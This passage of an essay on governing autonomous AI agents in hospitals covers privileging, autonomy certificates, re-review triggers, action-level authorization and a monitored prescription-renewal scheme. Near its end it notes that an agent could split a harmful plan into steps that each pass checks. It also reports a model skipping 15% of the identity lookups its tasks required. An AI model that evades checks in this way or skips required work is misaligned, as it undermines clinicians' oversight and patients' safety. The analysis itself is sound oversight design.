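Privileging also relies on safeguards that hospital policy doesn't create. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, points out that employees often don't do things they are permitted to do, because doing them would be wrong in the circumstances or could get them fired. Software can reproduce some workplace controls, such as requiring a second person's approval, but it is harder to replace personal liability, a career to protect, a conscience, and the independence of different people's errors.

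Nica, Istrate and Povoa (2026) write in *Passing is not entrusting* that a model can pass a medical examination, but nobody can hold it accountable for a clinical decision. The people and companies accountable in its place may try to avoid liability. For example, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for prescription renewals.

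LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US prescribers who should be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI prescribed. When the AI had acted without referring the case, they put most of the responsibility on the developer, the regulator and the health system. When it had referred the case and a clinician had agreed with it, they assigned the clinician more responsibility. Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in the answer. But the respondents' view is close to the plan from Bressman's group, which puts liability on whoever has control. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

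A surgeon's career depends on a reputation built over decades. For an AI agent, the nearest substitute for that reputation is the vendor's revenue, so a hospital could stop paying the vendor whenever it suspends the agent. Losing one customer's fees may not matter much to a large vendor, though, unless a public register prompts other customers to act. The hospital should also name an employee who is responsible for the agent's permissions and has the authority to stop it.

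Conscience can lead a doctor to refuse an act that the rules allow. Claude Opus 4.8 showed similar restraint in Lee's experiment. It never used the identity tool unnecessarily, even under the loosest policy, and in 17% of cases it noted in its written reasoning that the tool would expose the patient's identity and decided against using it. This restraint is useful, but it comes from training, so the next version may lack it. Under one policy, the model also skipped 15% of the identity lookups that its tasks required.

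Hospitals therefore have to write down in advance when an agent must stop. In LaRocco's survey, 67% of the prescribers would not permit AI prescribing unless the system automatically referred cases when its confidence fell below a threshold. Such a rule works only if low confidence indicates likely mistakes, and LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident.

Surgeons' errors are also partly independent of one another, which limits the damage from any one fault. Suppose each of a hospital's 20 surgeons has a 1% chance per year of developing a dangerous habit. The hospital can expect this about once every five years, affecting one patient in 20. An agent with the same 1% chance would develop a dangerous fault about once a century, but the fault would affect every patient it served. The average risk is the same, but the worst year is 20 times worse. The hospital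 has to manage this risk itself, by introducing updates gradually and keeping enough staff to take over from the agent.

### Certifying how independently an agent may work

Researchers have proposed several ways to authorize agents in general, not only in medicine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, suggest that an independent body issue each agent an "autonomy certificate". It would state the highest of five levels at which the agent may run, defined by the user's role:

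1. As an operator, the user directs every action.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off.
5. As an observer, the user can only watch and switch the agent off.

The developer would submit the agent, along with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, and the certifying body would run its own private tests. To estimate an agent's level, a tester could first have it attempt a set of tasks without help, then add help in stages until it reached a required score. The least help it needed to reach that score would indicate its level.

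A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew it, with a faster process for minor updates. Feng, McDonald and Zhang don't propose an expiry date. The main argument for certificates is that one expert body can run tests that a small clinic couldn't afford, and every buyer can use the result. Other frameworks, including the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), have begun to use the levels.

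However, a certificate of this kind limits how independently an agent works but doesn't ensure that it works well. An agent could stay at level 4 and still renew the wrong drugs. The levels are also coarse. Doctronic's AI would arguably be at level 4 both when physicians approve every renewal and when they handle only the referred cases, though the risks to patients are quite different. A certificate is closer to a surgeon's board certification than to a privilege. A hospital could count it as evidence but would still have to decide what the agent may do there.

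### Reviewing again when something changes

Other designs tie permission to changes in the agent. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires an agent to stop work when the provider releases a new version of its model, until the agent passes a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for reapproval when an agent gets new tools, when tool descriptions change, or when it delegates to other agents, because an agent approved to read a calendar might later gain access to email or payments without any change to its own code. *VITAL* instead recommends more retesting where the risk is higher.

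These designs suit agents because they respond to sudden changes that a fixed renewal date would miss. The retest must cover more than accuracy, since *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that an update can make an agent less consistent or predictable without changing its accuracy. Someone also has to notice when an agent changes. In the plan attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the AI that reaches the third phase may differ from the one physicians reviewed in the first.

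Shajari's design also responds to changes outside the agent. Suppose a company approves a trading agent after tests in calm markets, and then prices become volatile. The agent hasn't changed, but the evidence for trusting it no longer applies, so the system automatically lowers its trading limits or requires a person's approval. The system restores the wider permissions when new evidence supports them. If an order approved under the old limits is still queued, the system rejects it before it takes effect. A hospital could use this approach when a regulator issues a new warning about a drug.

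Shajari has tested the design only in simulated trading. The design also depends on people listing in advance the conditions each piece of evidence relies on, and it won't react to a condition that nobody listed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader lifecycle with risk-based checks at six phases, from specification to monitoring, but that lifecycle has no empirical validation yet.

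### Authorizing the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues that institutions have long controlled powerful people by requiring evidence when they act, rather than by monitoring how they think. In the paper's design, an AI agent can plan freely but can't carry out a high-risk action itself. It declares the action it wants to take, and a separate system issues a one-time code and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects a digitally signed statement from each source, tied to that code and valid only briefly. The system checks the signatures, applies fixed rules and refuses the action unless every requirement is met.

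For a controlled drug, the health record system might confirm the patient's details, a drug database might confirm there is no dangerous interaction, and a third source might confirm a valid federal registration to prescribe. These checks still work if the agent has changed without anyone knowing, so even a badly faulty update can't get a prescription past a failed interaction check.

Lee's experiment offers some support. In one model, checking each identity lookup before it ran cut the rate of unnecessary lookups that left no trace in the answer from 3.7% to almost zero. This was close to a best case, because the checkers received the same definition of "necessary" that the researchers used for grading.

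Checks on single actions can't assess judgment unless someone has reduced it to a list of facts. Duntsch had a valid license and the hospital's permission for the neck operation that led to Floella Brown's death, so a system that checked only for those would have let him proceed. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a source may sign a false statement, that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each pass the checks, and that the checks may cost too much for routine, high-volume work. Hospitals already combine the two approaches by requiring doctors to hold privileges and having pharmacists check their prescriptions.

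### An agent that renews prescriptions

The imaginary hospital wants an agent to handle 2,000 prescription renewals a month for its own patients, which take physicians 100 hours at three minutes each. The hospital appoints a committee of physicians, a pharmacist and a software safety specialist to decide on the agent's permissions. The vendor can present evidence and correct errors but has no vote. Most of the prescribers in LaRocco's survey would probably approve of denying the vendor a vote, since only 5% wanted AI companies to set the threshold for referring cases to a clinician.

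The agent may renew 30 common drugs at the same dose for up to 90 days and must refer everything else. The list leaves out drugs for abnormal heart rhythms, which Utah's office proposed removing from Doctronic's list in May 2026. It also leaves out blood thinners, which would need a separate permission. For these, the office proposed questions about bleeding and upcoming procedures, a physician visit after about 90 days, and current laboratory results.

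Before any renewal reaches the pharmacy, ordinary software checks that the drug and dose match an active prescription, that the required laboratory tests are recent, that the interaction database shows no warning, and that the patient has seen a clinician within the past year. The hospital can run these checks because it has the full health record. Doctronic relies mainly on patients' answers and a national prescription record, which may not show that a patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

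Physicians then approve the first 3,000 renewals individually, including at least 100 for each drug. These are about six weeks' worth of renewals and take 150 hours to review. If the physicians find no serious errors, the true error rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. The hospital also slips in 60 invented requests that contain a dangerous mistake, to check how carefully the physicians are reading. If they catch only 45 of the 60, the upper limit on the error rate is closer to 1 in 750.

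After that, the agent works alone and physicians check 100 randomly chosen renewals a week, plus a smaller sample of its refusals. A renewal counts as a failure if one physician objects and a second agrees. The hospital plots the failures on a CUSUM chart with an acceptable rate of 3%, an unacceptable rate of 6% and a threshold of 5. The chart would detect a doubling of the failure rate in about three weeks and give a false alarm about once every three years. The checks take almost a quarter of the physician time the agent saves.

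The committee also decides in advance what will reopen the review:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Change to the instructions or a tool | The new version processes the 3,000 stored requests; physicians read every case where its decision differs |
| New model | The same test, then physicians approve the next 300 live renewals |
| New drug | Physicians approve the first 300 renewals of that drug |
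| New power, such as changing a dose | A new application |
| Alarm, serious error or unexplained change in weekly tests | Physicians approve every renewal until the committee knows the cause |
| Twelve months since approval | The permission ends unless the committee votes to renew it |

The stored requests save physicians a great deal of time because they read only the cases in which a new version makes a different decision. If that happens in 2% of the requests, they have 60 cases to read, which takes three hours. The vendor never sees these requests, so it can't adjust the agent to pass them.

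### Where the scheme would fail

Even with a perfect record in the first review, the agent could have a serious error rate of just under 1 in 1,000, or about 24 errors a year. The upper limit on the error rate is much higher for any single drug, because 100 clean cases can't rule out a rate of 3%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If the results for each drug had a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 cases would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the overall limit would be roughly 1 in 170.

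Requiring a clean record could also reject a good agent. An agent that averages one serious error in 10,000 renewals has about a 26% chance of making at least one in its first 3,000. The committee could accept a single error and extend the review to about 4,750 cases, which would take nearly 240 hours. But if the vendor fixes the cause of the error, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the changed agent.

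Stored requests can't fully test a new model because the agent also talks to patients. The new version might ask different questions or fail to follow up on a worrying answer, and a replay of old conversations would not show this. The 300 live renewals test the conversations, but they can only show that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. Repeating the full review would be safer, but with three new models a year, physicians would approve every renewal for four and a half months of the year.

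Some harm doesn't appear in any single case. Each renewal of a blood-pressure drug may be correct while a new problem with the patient goes unnoticed for months. The required annual visit helps, but a physician who reads one renewal for three minutes will rarely see the pattern.

A small clinic couldn't use the scheme alone. At 200 renewals a month, the first review would take 15 months, longer than the permission lasts. The clinic could instead rely on a larger hospital's review of the same version and add 300 cases of its own, much as hospitals rely on one another's decisions about telemedicine doctors. It would then have to trust that it and the hospital were running the same version.

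The most serious weakness may be the hospital's own interest in keeping the agent. The Utah Department of Commerce says that the state has no stake in the financial results of the companies it supervises. A hospital that saves 100 physician hours a month does have a stake, even if its committee is completely independent of the vendor. Once it has moved those physicians to other work, ending the permission would leave 2,000 renewals a month with nobody to handle them. Patients could miss doses, so the committee would have a respectable reason to keep a doubtful agent running. The hospital could reduce this pressure by keeping enough staff to take over the renewals, but it would lose part of the saving that led it to use the agent.
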